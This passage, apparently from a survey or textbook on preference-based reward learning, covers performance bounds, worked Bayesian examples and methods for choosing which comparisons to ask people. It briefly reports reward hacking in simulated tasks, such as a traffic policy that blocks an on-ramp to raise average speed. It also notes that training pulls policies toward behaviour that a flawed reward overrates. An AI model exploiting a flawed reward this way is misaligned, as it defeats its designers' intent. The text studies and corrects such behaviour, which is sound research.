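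A person can supply the 25 answers with far fewer than 25 comparisons. Someone who already had the ranking could check that the learned policy beats the best demonstration and that the do-nothing policy loses to the worst, and the other 23 answers would follow. If the two new recordings could belong anywhere in the ranking, binary search would place each with at most four comparisons. There are 13 × 14 = 182 ways to insert two recordings into a ranking of 12, so the 25 answers carry at most 7.5 bits. Treating them as independent would overstate the evidence, as it does for the original 66.

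The test was also easy, because the new ranks agreed with the true game scores and nobody had to watch the recordings and judge them. The researchers picked two policies at opposite extremes and added both at once, so the results don't separate their effects. They didn't add two ordinary recordings for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from choosing unusual ones. They report no policy trained on the revised posterior, so the experiment shows better evaluation but not better play.

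Some of the improvement was almost automatic, because adding a game by the learned policy that beats every demonstration has to raise that policy's predicted return. Policies A to D are a fairer check because they supplied none of the new evidence. Their order was correct both before and after that evidence was added, though policy A's bound fell from 0.5 to 0.3.

A smaller test in Seaquest had more mixed results. Brown and colleagues added a single 3,000-step segment of idleness, ranked below the demonstrations. The idle policy's mean fell from 2,471.6 to −321.7 and its bound from 842.5 to −578.2, which corrected the worst error in the original posterior. But policy A's bound fell from 10.8 to −0.5, and policy D, narrowly the best of the four, had ranked just behind C and dropped below B as well.

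### One answer in the brick game

The person in the running example now compares a typical game by M, which hits two lower and three upper bricks, with demonstration D2, which hits two lower bricks, and prefers M.

| Weights (lower, upper) | Prior | Return of M | Return of D2 | Chance of preferring M | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/3 | 5 | 2 | 0.953 | 0.635 |
| (1, 0) | 1/3 | 2 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
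| (1, −1) | 1/3 | −1 | 2 | 0.047 | 0.032 |

M's mean return rises from 2 to

$$0.635 \times 5 + 0.333 \times 2 + 0.032 \times (-1) = 3.81$$

M's bound rises from −1 to 2, because the candidate that makes upper bricks harmful now has a probability of 3.2 percent, below the 5 percent cut-off. D2 still has a mean and a bound of 2, so M is now at least as good on both measures. Either answer would have settled which of the two to use. If the person had preferred D2, M's mean would have dropped to 0.19 and its bound would have stayed at −1, making D2 the better choice.

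The two answers were equally likely beforehand, and the average of 3.81 and 0.19 is 2, the mean M started with. Asking a question doesn't raise a policy's expected return on average, since good news and bad news balance. What does fall on average is the variance. If $V$ is the policy's return under the unknown reward function and $a$ is the answer, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(V) = \mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathrm{Var}(V \mid a)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_a\big(\mathbb{E}[V \mid a]\big)$$

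The last term can't be negative, so the average variance after the answer can't exceed the variance before it. In the example, the initial variance of 6 splits into 2.72 that remains on average and 3.28 that the answer removes. This assumes that people answer as the model predicts.

A particular answer can still increase the variance. Suppose the person had preferred M twice and then chosen D2 when shown the same pair a third time. The third answer would have raised the variance of M's return from 1.58 to 1.87, because it casts doubt on a conclusion that had seemed fairly certain.

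The bound can behave worse than the variance, because an informative question can lower it on average. Suppose we start from the posterior in the table and ask about M and D2 once more. The person has a 77 percent chance of preferring M again, which leaves the bound at 2, and a 23 percent chance of preferring D2, which raises the harmful candidate's probability to 13 percent and lowers the bound to −1. The expected bound after the question is therefore 1.32, lower than the current 2. If engineers judged a questioning method by how high it raised the bound, they would reward it for stopping once the bound looked good. The bound moves in large jumps here because there are only three candidates, but a percentile can also fall on average with many candidates.

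### Which policy to show

Which policy to show depends on what the existing answers have not settled. M was worth showing because it hits upper bricks. A do-nothing game would have been useless here because it differs from D2 only in the number of lower bricks, and all three candidates assign the same value to those. In Seaquest, however, the do-nothing game was what the ranking lacked.

Neither an idle policy nor a random one needs training. A recording of the idle policy can be used to test whether the inferred reward function gives reward for survival alone. Random behaviour is more varied, but it rarely gets far enough into a difficult task to show advanced behaviour.

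An earlier version of the learned policy is a closer match to the current one. The algorithm in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) compares each round's policy with the previous round's, which tests whether the latest training improved the policy. But if training changed the policy little, the person has to choose between two nearly identical recordings.

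Rollouts from the current best policy are a good place to look for mistakes in the learned reward because, as Tien and colleagues found, training on a mistaken reward pulls a policy towards behaviour that the reward overrates. However, using them requires training a policy before each round of questions. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) begins with a fixed set of comparisons, then draws two samples from the posterior, computes a policy for each and compares the pair. In the brick game, the samples (1, 1) and (1, −1) would produce one policy that aims for upper bricks and one that avoids them. A person's choice between the two would be very informative.

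*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) is the closest later work to the Breakout test. Its method trains a policy on a flawed, human-written reward function, then asks for comparisons between that policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy, which serves as the baseline. It learns a correction to the reward from the answers, retrains the policy, and repeats the cycle.

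The experiments used four simulated tasks in which the written reward leads to bad behaviour. In a traffic task, the reward is the average speed of cars on a motorway, and the trained policy blocks the on-ramp so that slower traffic can't merge. In a pandemic task, the reward omits the political cost of lockdowns, and the policy keeps strict rules in place when infections are low. The other two tasks involve insulin doses and watering tomatoes. A program with access to the true reward supplied all the answers, with Bradley-Terry noise.

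The method matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks within the number of answers allowed. One alternative also corrected the written reward, but it drew both trajectories from the learned policy and picked the pairs with the most uncertain answers. It often failed to find the right correction even after many answers. If both trajectories block the on-ramp, the person cannot indicate that blocking it was the problem. The reference policy does not need to be good, since the method still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference was a randomly initialised network.

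A poor baseline is risky because, when a bad policy beats a worse one, an algorithm can fit the answer by raising the reward for what the bad policy did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw this with the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, and results became lower and less stable. Their version adds penalties that favour lowering the rejected trajectory's reward and leaving the preferred one's unchanged. The Breakout test avoided the problem by ranking the learned policy above every demonstration and the idle policy below them all.

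This work extends the questioning part of the Breakout test to more tasks and many more rounds, but does not extend the part about bounds. The method keeps a single reward function instead of a posterior. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that people find it hard to supply a prior over reward functions and that learned priors may be brittle.

### Asking where the possible loss is greatest

A learner with a posterior can ask about the behaviour with the worst bound. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed this idea for a robot that learns from demonstrations. In their example, a person places a vase in the centre of a table. The person may want it in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a particular cup. If the robot guesses wrong, it will do fine on this table but badly on the next one.

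Their algorithm, ActiveVaR, works as follows:

1. Sample reward functions from the posterior and compute the best policy for the most probable one.
2. For every possible starting situation, compute the 95 percent bound on that policy's loss and treat it as the situation's risk.
3. Ask the person about the situation with the highest risk, update the posterior and repeat until the highest risk falls below a chosen limit.

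The person either supplies the correct action for that situation or watches the robot's attempt and marks the good and bad parts. ActiveVaR therefore doesn't use comparisons, but its method for choosing what to show can also be used to choose comparisons.

One of the small grid examples shows how ActiveVaR differs from a general search for uncertainty. An older algorithm, which asks wherever the right action is least certain, put its second question next to a blue square. Every route from that side of the grid had to cross blue, so the answer could not have changed what the robot should do. ActiveVaR asked about a yellow square that the robot could avoid.

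In larger grids with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced the loss faster than random questions or the older algorithm when people supplied actions. Its advantage over random questions was modest where every part of the grid was informative and larger in a layout with few informative places. In a similar layout, random questions needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01.

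ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds to choose which attempt to show the person, while a method that calculates how much information the person's markings would provide took 866 seconds. The slower method learned more from each question. ActiveVaR is fast partly because it reuses solutions the demonstration-based inference has already computed for its control problems, so it suits only tasks small enough for that kind of inference.

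With comparisons, a substitute that takes little computation is to show a rollout of the policy with the lowest bound on its return. This rule would have picked the learned policy in Breakout, where its bound was −370.2, and the idle policy in Beam Rider. But in Seaquest the idle policy had the highest bound of the five policies tested, so the rule would have picked it last. A search for risk under the posterior can only find mistakes on which the sampled reward functions disagree, and in Seaquest nearly all of them shared the same mistake.

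Showing the policy with the highest predicted mean would have caught all three cases, but it would have missed the do-nothing policy in Breakout, which had the second-highest mean. These are only a few cases, and the rule is easy to see in hindsight, but it is sound because a policy with a high predicted return is either good, in which case an answer confirms it, or exposes an error that further training would exploit.

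*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives another reason to go beyond the original recordings: demonstrations may rarely include the risky situations where reliable behaviour matters most. People also pay more attention to some features than others when demonstrating. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, consider someone who teaches a robot arm to carry a knife and keeps it well away from the stove, but is careless about its distance from other people. Their method detects the neglected features, discards what the demonstrations implied about them, and then asks the person to compare trajectories that differ in those features. In simulation, this beat the standard active method by up to 30.8 percent when questions were few.

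### Why reward models need examples of bad behaviour

The idle policies did well because the training data contain too few examples of that kind of failure. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, argue that robots trained with general-purpose reward models can score well while knocking things over for the same reason. These reward models are neural networks that take a video of a robot and score how well it is doing its task.

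The researchers tested three such models on videos of real robots that people had rated in RoboArena, a benchmark in which several laboratories run the same robot policies. The first model was trained on successful recordings and artificially spoiled copies of them. The second was GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, prompted to score the video. The third was a vision-language model trained to predict progress. For each pair of videos, the researchers checked whether the model ranked the two in the same order as the human rater.

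The models agreed with people on 72 to 77 percent of pairs for picking up and placing objects, a percentage in the low or middle 60s for pouring and turning objects over, and 52 to 62 percent for using tools. Guessing would give 50 percent. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but the predicted reward kept rising in all three models because the lid was still moving toward the table.

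Tian and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version examples of failure before it scored each video. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8 percent on simple tasks such as picking and pushing. For pouring and tool use, accuracy improved only when the examples also included a score for each moment, showing where the reward should have dropped. Adding these scores raised accuracy by about 10 percent.

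The experiment supports their position, though not conclusively. The failure descriptions came from feedback on the same tasks that the model then judged, so the gains on unfamiliar tasks may be smaller. None of the three conditions added successful videos instead, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model needed bad examples or just more examples.

The objection most relevant to performance bounds is that better uncertainty estimates could replace bad data. A reward model that recognised unfamiliar behaviour could score it cautiously, so nobody would have to collect examples of failure. Tian and colleagues reply that it is extremely hard to work out how often a model approves of bad examples when only good ones are available. The Atari results support both sides. In Beam Rider, the posterior gave the idle policy a terrible bound despite having no examples of idleness. In Seaquest,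 it gave the idle policy an excellent bound until a single bad example corrected the error. Uncertainty estimates can reduce the need for bad data, but someone still has to check that they respond to the failures that matter.

### Showing failures without causing them

Losing a game of Breakout does no harm, and a language model can produce bad answers as easily as good ones. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) takes advantage of this to search for poor responses that a reward model rates highly. Each round, it adds about 1,000 pairs in which a baseline model's response is labeled as better, without asking people to confirm each label.

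On a real robot, the rollouts are the main burden. Each one takes physical time, someone has to reset the scene, and a policy bad enough to be informative may break the robot or hurt a person. The policy with the worst bound is often too dangerous to run. Researchers also tend to discard the failures they record, because methods that imitate demonstrations don't use them. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, finds that the large public collections of robot recordings still consist mostly of successes. Newer collections have begun to include more failures, and one has about 5,000 real failures labelled by cause.

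Tian and colleagues mainly ask laboratories to stop throwing away the failures that occur in ordinary operation. A failure that has already happened can be shown to a person with no further loss. They don't ask laboratories to cause accidents on purpose, although they consider that plausible in controlled tests.

The other option is to ask about simulated trajectories. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) trained a model of how the environment responds to actions and used it to generate trajectories that no machine had carried out. They searched for four kinds: those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, those on which several reward networks disagreed, and those unlike anything already labelled. A simulated user marked each step as good, unsafe or neutral, though the method could use comparisons instead.

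Reddy and colleagues tested their method, which asks the user about invented trajectories, on a navigation task where the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. The agent started far from the trap during training and close to it in the final test. When they asked only about real rollouts of the current policy, those rollouts almost never went near the trap, so the reward model learned nothing about it and the agent fell in 75 percent of the time. With invented trajectories, the reward model recognised every unsafe position and the agent never entered one, even while the user was answering.

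The task was set up to favour invented behaviour, and asking about such behaviour isn't completely safe, because the model of the environment has to be learned from data. Reddy and colleagues trained theirs on random actions, which could themselves be dangerous. They suggest using safe demonstrations and records of past failures instead, or reusing one model for many tasks so that it only has to be trained once. How realistic the invented behaviour should be depended on the task. In the navigation task, it was essential to show positions that the agent couldn't have reached from its starting point, but in a car-racing game the method worked best when every trajectory was physically possible.

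A simulator can also be wrong about the failure itself. The 2026 survey notes that simulated failures depend on the simulator's appearance, its physics and its designers' list of what can go wrong. Rollouts of the actual policy show errors closer to those it will make in use, but only the errors that this policy makes. Tian and colleagues therefore propose a cycle in which real failures are used to improve the simulator, the simulator produces more varied failures for people to judge, and the corrected reward model goes back to the real robot. For a question about a dangerous policy, this suggests showing the person a simulated rollout first and running the policy on the robot only if the answer leaves the policy's bound acceptably high.

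## Choosing which comparison to ask next

Recordings, rollouts and simulated trajectories supply far more pairs than anyone could judge. A thousand trajectories form 499,500 pairs. An acquisition function scores every available pair, and the algorithm asks about the one with the highest score. Scoring pairs only by how hard their answers are to predict can select a pair whose answer is completely unpredictable but carries no information about the reward.

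### Disagreement, volume and information

Ensemble disagreement is the most common score of this kind for neural reward models, according to Zhou and Biyik. If a share $v$ of the networks in the ensemble predicts that the person will prefer the first trajectory, the variance of the predictions is $v(1-v)$. The algorithm selects the pair with the largest variance as the next comparison.

Counting votes ignores how far apart the networks' predictions are. Suppose two networks in the brick game have learned the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). They split evenly whether a game has one extra upper brick or three, so both questions get the same score, although the second is much easier for a person to answer reliably. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) instead uses the standard deviation of the rewards predicted by several small networks trained on top of one frozen language model, so larger disagreements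 count for more.

Volume removal, the score that Sadigh and colleagues used for their simulated car, works with a posterior. It measures how much probability the multiplication in Bayes' rule is expected to take away before the rescaling:

$$V(q) = 1 - \sum_a \bar P(a \mid q)^2, \qquad \bar P(a \mid q) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[P(a \mid w, q)\big]$$

With two possible answers, the score reaches its maximum of 0.5 when both are equally likely. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a question showing the same trajectory twice always reaches this maximum. Either answer halves the probability of every candidate, and rescaling then restores the original probabilities, so the answer provides no information. They argue that volume removal has worked in practice only because search programs tend to stop at some other pair before finding one like this.

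Information gain avoids the problem by subtracting the part of the uncertainty that comes from the person:

$$I(q) = H(a \mid q) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(a \mid w, q)\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy in bits. The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is to the algorithm. The second measures how unpredictable it would remain if the algorithm knew the true weights. The difference equals the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights. Given $N$ weight vectors sampled from the posterior, a program can estimate it as

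$$I(q) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_a\sum_{w} P(a \mid w, q)\,\log_2\frac{N\,P(a \mid w, q)}{\sum_{w'}P(a \mid w', q)}$$

In the brick game, the three candidates can serve as the samples. Before any answer about upper bricks, their chances of preferring M to D2 are 0.953, 0.5 and 0.047, which average to 0.5. For the answer "M", the three terms of the inner sum are 0.886, 0 and −0.161. The answer "D2" gives the same terms in reverse order. The six terms total 1.45, and dividing by the three samples gives 0.48 bits.

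Two more games help show how the scores differ. Game S has two lower-brick hits and one upper-brick hit, and game L has five lower and six upper. The table gives scores for five questions from the same starting point, with all three candidates equally likely.

| Question | Feature difference | Volume removed | Entropy of the answer | Entropy if the weights were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
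| D2 or D2 | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| D2 or D1 | (1, 0) | 0.39 | 0.840 | 0.840 | 0.000 |
| S or D2 | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.107 |
| M or D2 | (0, 3) | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.517 | 0.483 |
| L or D2 | (3, 6) | 0.44 | 0.918 | 0.184 | 0.734 |

The answer to D2 against itself is a coin flip, so it gives no information about the weights. L against D2 is the most informative question in the table, but volume removal ranks it below D2 against itself. Its answer is more predictable, since two of the three candidates favour L, but the person has a clear preference whichever candidate is correct, so the answer reveals a lot about the weights.

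Information gain also falls as answers accumulate. Once the person has preferred M to D2, asking the same question again yields only 0.26 bits.

### Fisher information and near-ties

Statisticians often keep a single best estimate of the weights instead of a set of samples. They score a comparison by its Fisher information, which measures how precisely the answer would pin down the weights near that estimate. Let $z$ be the feature difference between the two trajectories and $p$ the estimated chance of preferring the first. With $\beta = 1$, Liu and colleagues give the information from one comparison as

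$$p(1-p)\,zz^{\top}$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the outer product $zz^{\top}$ is $z_i z_j$, so the matrix grows with the square of the feature difference. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the person is equally likely to choose either trajectory, and 0.045 when they would choose the first 95.3 percent of the time. A valuable comparison therefore has a large feature difference and an uncertain outcome.

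At the estimate (1, 0), M against D2 has $p = 0.5$ and supplies $0.25 \times 9 = 2.25$ units of Fisher information about the upper weight. D2 against itself also has $p = 0.5$, but its feature difference is zero, so it supplies none. L against D2 supplies $0.045 \times 36 = 1.63$ units, less than M against D2, although its information gain is higher. The two measures disagree because Fisher information describes small errors around one estimate, while the three candidates are far apart. Liu and colleagues warn that nobody has fully studied how good such local approximations are for deep reward models.

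An algorithm chooses a set of questions by adding up their information matrices. D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the sum, which shrinks the volume of the region of plausible weights. G-optimal design minimises the largest variance among the predicted reward differences.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that both designs waste questions when the goal is to predict which item in each pair is better. That requires only the sign of each reward difference. If the confidence interval for a difference runs from 1 to 9, the sign is already settled and nothing is gained by narrowing the interval. If it runs from −0.2 to 0.3, the sign is still unknown. Their greedy algorithm asks about the pair with the highest value of

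$$D(z) - |\hat w \cdot z|$$

where $D(z)$ is the half-width of the interval and $\hat w \cdot z$ is the estimated reward difference. The score favours near-ties, but only while their signs remain uncertain.

For example, suppose there are $d$ pairs, each depending on its own weight, and all the reward differences are 1 except for one small difference, $\epsilon$. A G-optimal method spreads its questions almost evenly and needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ answers, while the greedy method needs on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the G-optimal method needs about 10,000 answers and the greedy method about 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

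Zhao and Jun's formal guarantee belongs to a second, more elaborate algorithm. With a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, it predicts every pair correctly after a number of answers whose leading term is proportional to

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\max_{z}\frac{z^{\top}H_\lambda^{-1}z}{(w^*\cdot z)^2}$$

Here $w^*$ is the true weight vector, $\lambda$ gives the share of questions asked about each pair, and $H_\lambda$ is the resulting average information matrix. The numerator reflects the uncertainty about a pair's reward difference, and the denominator is the square of the true difference. The pair with the largest ratio determines how many questions are needed, so the algorithm divides its questions to minimize that ratio.

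Ignoring logarithmic factors, this leading term is at most about 2.8 times a proven lower bound for any method with the same reliability, if people choose the better option no more than 95 percent of the time on any pair. The factor rises to about 19 if some choices are 99.3 percent certain. The guarantee assumes that no pair is an exact tie. It also requires a final round that repeats every comparison from the main phase, because the confidence bound doesn't hold for answers that influenced which questions came next.

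Zhao and Jun tested the greedy algorithm on Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless responses. A frozen language model supplied the features, and the algorithm chose comparisons in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, it predicted held-out preferences more accurately on average than five alternatives, including random selection. D-optimal design did well early but improved little later. Always choosing the comparison with the smallest estimated difference started slowly and eventually caught up.

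The same simple rule failed badly in a synthetic test of the more elaborate algorithm. Of the 100 pairs, 40 were near-ties that all depended on the same direction of the weights, and the rule used most of its questions on them. The answers gave little information about the other directions, so predictions for many easy pairs remained uncertain. A small estimated difference is by itself a poor reason to ask about a pair, even when the goal is to predict every pair accurately.

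### Questions that change the decision

Information gain counts every bit about the weights equally, whether or not it affects what the system should do. Comparing L with D2 provides 50% more information than comparing M with D2. But suppose the engineers only need to choose between policy M and repeating D2. Without another answer, both have an expected return of 2. Asking about M and D2, then following the option with the higher mean, raises the expected return to 2.91. Asking about L and D2 instead raises it to 2.95, and perfect knowledge of the weights would raise it to 3. Much of the extra information from L and D2 helps identify the candidate (1, 0), under which M and D2 are worth the same.

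*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot collecting food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot has time for only one of two sensible routes. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so it needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn the whole reward function would ask about all four foods.

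Their algorithm, IDRL, samples reward functions from the posterior and trains a policy for each. These become the candidate policies. It then chooses a question in two steps:

$$\pi_1,\pi_2 = \arg\max_{\pi,\pi'} H\big(V(\pi)-V(\pi')\big), \qquad q^* = \arg\max_q I\big(V(\pi_1)-V(\pi_2);\,a \mid q\big)$$

IDRL first finds the two policies whose difference in return $V$ is most uncertain, then the question whose answer gives the most information about that difference. With a Gaussian posterior, these are the two policies with the largest variance in their difference and the question expected to leave the smallest variance. IDRL doesn't try to identify the single best policy, because it matters little which of two almost equally good policies the engineers use.

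In one test, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and the algorithm could request 20 ratings of short clips. Regret is how far the final policy's return falls below that of a policy trained on the true reward.

| Method | Regret, swimming robot | Regret, four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
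| IDRL, policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |
| IDRL, policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Choosing questions by information gain about the reward did no better than choosing them at random, because it spread the questions over the whole corridor. IDRL began with clips near the starting point and moved on as the policy learned to travel further. But IDRL needed more computation, and its runs with frequent policy updates took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the simpler methods.

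Those experiments used ratings, and the results with comparisons were less decisive. In a driving simulator, IDRL was only slightly better than ordinary information gain. On eight standard movement tasks with 1,400 simulated comparisons, it learned faster on average but did worse than random selection on a few tasks, including one with a simulated running cheetah. Lindner and colleagues also caution that a reward learned for one environment may not generalise well to another.

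Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer specify what it means for two reward functions to be alike. The function $f(w,w')$ measures this similarity. It might record whether the two give the same answers to a set of comparisons, or whether they rank trajectories in the same way. The algorithm asks the question expected to leave a posterior whose members are as alike as possible:

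$$q^* = \arg\max_q\sum_a\frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[P(a \mid w,q)\,P(a \mid w',q)\,f(w,w')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[P(a \mid w,q)\big]}$$

The expectations use samples from the current posterior. Weighting each pair of samples by the two answer probabilities approximates the posterior after answer $a$, so the program doesn't have to draw new samples for every possible answer. Ordinary information gain is a special case of the formula.

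The similarity measure can use trajectories from the setting where the system will work, even if the questions come from a different one. Two experiments tested this with simulated users. In one, the algorithm asked about a simulated Sawyer robot arm to learn where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient, and the reward then had to work for a different arm. In the other, it asked about comments in a veterinary forum on Reddit to learn a measure of writing quality for a philosophy forum. The new method beat information gain in both, and by up to 85 percent across the experiments. However, choosing $f$ to match the goal doesn't guarantee the best result. On the Reddit task, the variant designed to match answers scored better on the ranking measure than the variant designed for that measure.

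All these methods are greedy, meaning they pick the best next question without planning later ones. Bıyık and colleagues offered a proof in 2019 that greedy information gain comes close to the best possible sequence of questions. Ellis and colleagues, including Bıyık, later wrote that no such guarantee is known. The 2019 proof relies on diminishing returns within a set of questions. When each question depends on earlier answers, the proof requires a stronger form of diminishing returns, which common acquisition functions don't have.

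### Searching a pool or constructing a question

Most of these methods score every question in a pool. Bıyık and colleagues generated and searched 500,000 random pairs for each task. In their driving test, Lindner and colleagues trained policies for 200 random reward functions and considered all 19,900 pairs of policies as questions. Using a pool guarantees that every trajectory is possible, but the pool may not include the best question.

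The alternative is to calculate what the best question would be. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, do this for a model in which each item is a point in space and people prefer items closer to their own ideal point. Because the posterior over the ideal point is roughly Gaussian, the best pair lies on either side of its mean, along the direction in which it is widest. A simple search determines how far apart the two items should be.

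Constructing a question takes far less computation than searching a pool. With $N$ samples, $P$ pairs and $d$ features, scoring a pool takes on the order of $PNd$ operations, and constructing a question takes about $Nd^2$. With 1,000 samples, 64 features and the 499,500 pairs mentioned earlier, scoring the pool takes roughly 32 billion operations and constructing a question takes roughly 4 million.

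A constructed point may not correspond to anything a person can look at. A program can set a simulated robot's controls to any values, and constructed questions gave the best results in every simulated robot test. But a program can't easily write a summary that matches a chosen list of 128 numbers. For fixed collections, Nadagouda and colleagues keep the real pairs that resemble the ideal pair and calculate information gain only for those. On a collection of Reddit summaries, this predicted preferences about as well as scoring the entire pool, in much less time. Replacing each ideal point separately with its nearest real neighbour worked less well in a small collection, because the two neighbours may no longer form a useful pair.

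The brick game's linear rewards are better suited to constructing questions than the ideal-point model suggests. A game like L would make a good question according to the information-gain formula, so a program could search over the game's controls to find one, as Sadigh and colleagues did with their simulated car.

### Questions people can answer

Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second considered equally likely. Volume removal splits this range in half by having the robot ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would eliminate half the possibilities, but hardly anyone could see the difference between the two speeds. They say volume removal chooses this question because it considers only the robot's uncertainty about the answer and ignores the person's.

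One study compared volume removal with information gain, using 15 people for two simulated tasks and 12 for a physical robot arm. For each task, every participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) also reports faster learning with information gain in every task it tested.

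An estimated difference can be small for two reasons, which explains the apparent conflict with the case for near-ties. In the brick game, the average weights are (1, 0), which makes M and D2 an exact tie, but the person has a strong preference under two of the three candidates, so the question is probably easy to answer. D2 against itself is a tie under every candidate, so thinking longer wouldn't help the person choose. Information gain distinguishes the two cases, but a score based on a single estimate can't without some measure of its uncertainty.

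Real near-ties matter if the aim is to rank every pair correctly, as in Zhao and Jun's work, but Xing's lower bounds show that they take many answers to settle. Zhao and Jun used recorded or simulated labels, so their experiments didn't test whether people became tired or careless when most questions involved near-ties. Evidence also suggests that pairs with a large gap in quality train language models better. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) finds that simple baselines can be competitive when the language model is already strong, so any claim that a selection rule helps needs a comparison with random choice.

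A query can also let people say that two options are about equal. Bıyık and colleagues add a threshold $\delta$, the smallest difference in reward that a person notices. At $\delta = 1$, the value in their simulations, someone comparing D2 with itself would choose "about equal" 46 percent of the time. The extra option raises the value of asking about M and D2 from 0.48 to 0.63 bits, because a person who doesn't care about upper bricks can say so instead of guessing. It consistently reduced the number of wrong answers in their simulations.

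The value of a question also depends on who answers it. Asking a rater with $\beta = 1/3$ about M and D2 gives only 0.11 bits, the same as asking a rater with $\beta = 1$ about S and D2. Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose the comparison and the rater together. Many of these methods assume that each rater is equally reliable on every topic, but newer ones let reliability vary with the type of question.

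Information gain can't correct a mistaken model of the person. Under this criterion, a question counts as easy if the assumed choice model predicts a confident answer. If people overlook one of the features, a question that counts as easy may be hard in practice.

### Directing questions and attention to neglected features

Merker and colleagues address that problem for a robot that has already seen some demonstrations. The standard active method starts from the demonstrations, so the robot can begin with confident but wrong beliefs about features the person neglected. It then has to use its first questions to correct them.

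Their method first sorts the features into three groups. It detects neglected features from how much they vary across the demonstrations. It finds irrelevant ones by asking a language model ten times whether a typical person would care about each feature. It then fits a Gaussian distribution to the posterior from the demonstrations and edits that Gaussian one group at a time.

| Features | What the demonstrations provide | Informed prior |
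|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Reliable evidence | Keeps the fitted mean and spread |
| Neglected | Misleading evidence | Flat, so all values are equally plausible |
| Irrelevant | Accidental correlations | Centred on zero with a narrow spread |

After this, the robot selects questions by ordinary information gain. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so the highest-scoring pairs automatically differ in those features.

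The method also attaches an explanation to each question. For example, the robot tells the person that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks them to focus on that. The choice model then uses a separate $\beta$ for each feature, set to zero for every feature the explanation leaves out, so the person's answer can change only the weights of the features mentioned.

The simulations used two scenes, one with a robot arm carrying a sharp utensil near a stove and one with the arm carrying coffee near a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four distractors, and the simulated teacher neglected one or two of the relevant features. This made 20 combinations across the two scenes, each repeated five times. The score was the true reward of the 20 test trajectories with the highest learned reward.

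Averaged over all combinations, the informed prior beat the standard method by 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten. The largest gain, 30.8 percent, came after four questions in the stove scene, when the teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. Replacing the original posterior with a Gaussian without the edits made results worse, so the improvement came from the edits. Correcting only the irrelevant features helped less than the full method.

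Explanations gave mixed results in simulation. When the teacher had neglected two features, adding explanations to the informed prior made little difference. When the teacher had neglected only one, performance rose early and then declined. The answers kept increasing the weight on the named feature but gave no information about how to balance it against the others.

Merker and colleagues then tested the coffee scene with 12 people. Each person tried all four combinations of standard or informed prior, with or without explanations, and answered ten questions about each of two neglected features. The informed prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward by a similar amount, and using both improved it the most. Explanations also made the questions easier to understand and answer, and lowered the average workload rating from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale.

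Explanations may have helped people more than simulated users because the simulated users already weighed every feature perfectly, but participants didn't significantly prefer having explanations. One liked knowing what the robot was unsure about, while another wanted to balance the features without being told where to look. The task was also simpler than ordinary use because the researchers told participants which four goals to pursue and scored the result against a fixed reward. The study therefore doesn't show how well the method recovers people's own preferences.

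The robot in the study always had the correct list of neglected features, but in the simulations it sometimes got the list wrong. If it classified a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good evidence and reset that feature's average weight to zero. It then did worse than a version with the correct list until enough answers had replaced the lost evidence. This happened in the coffee scene with the feature for height above the table.

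The opposite mistake, in which the robot overlooks a neglected feature, could be worse. The informed prior then keeps the misleading evidence as if it were reliable, so few questions will concern that feature. With explanations, the choice model also excludes the feature for every answer, so even a person who noticed the problem couldn't correct it through comparisons. The method never revises its list as answers arrive, and Merker and colleagues leave that to future work.

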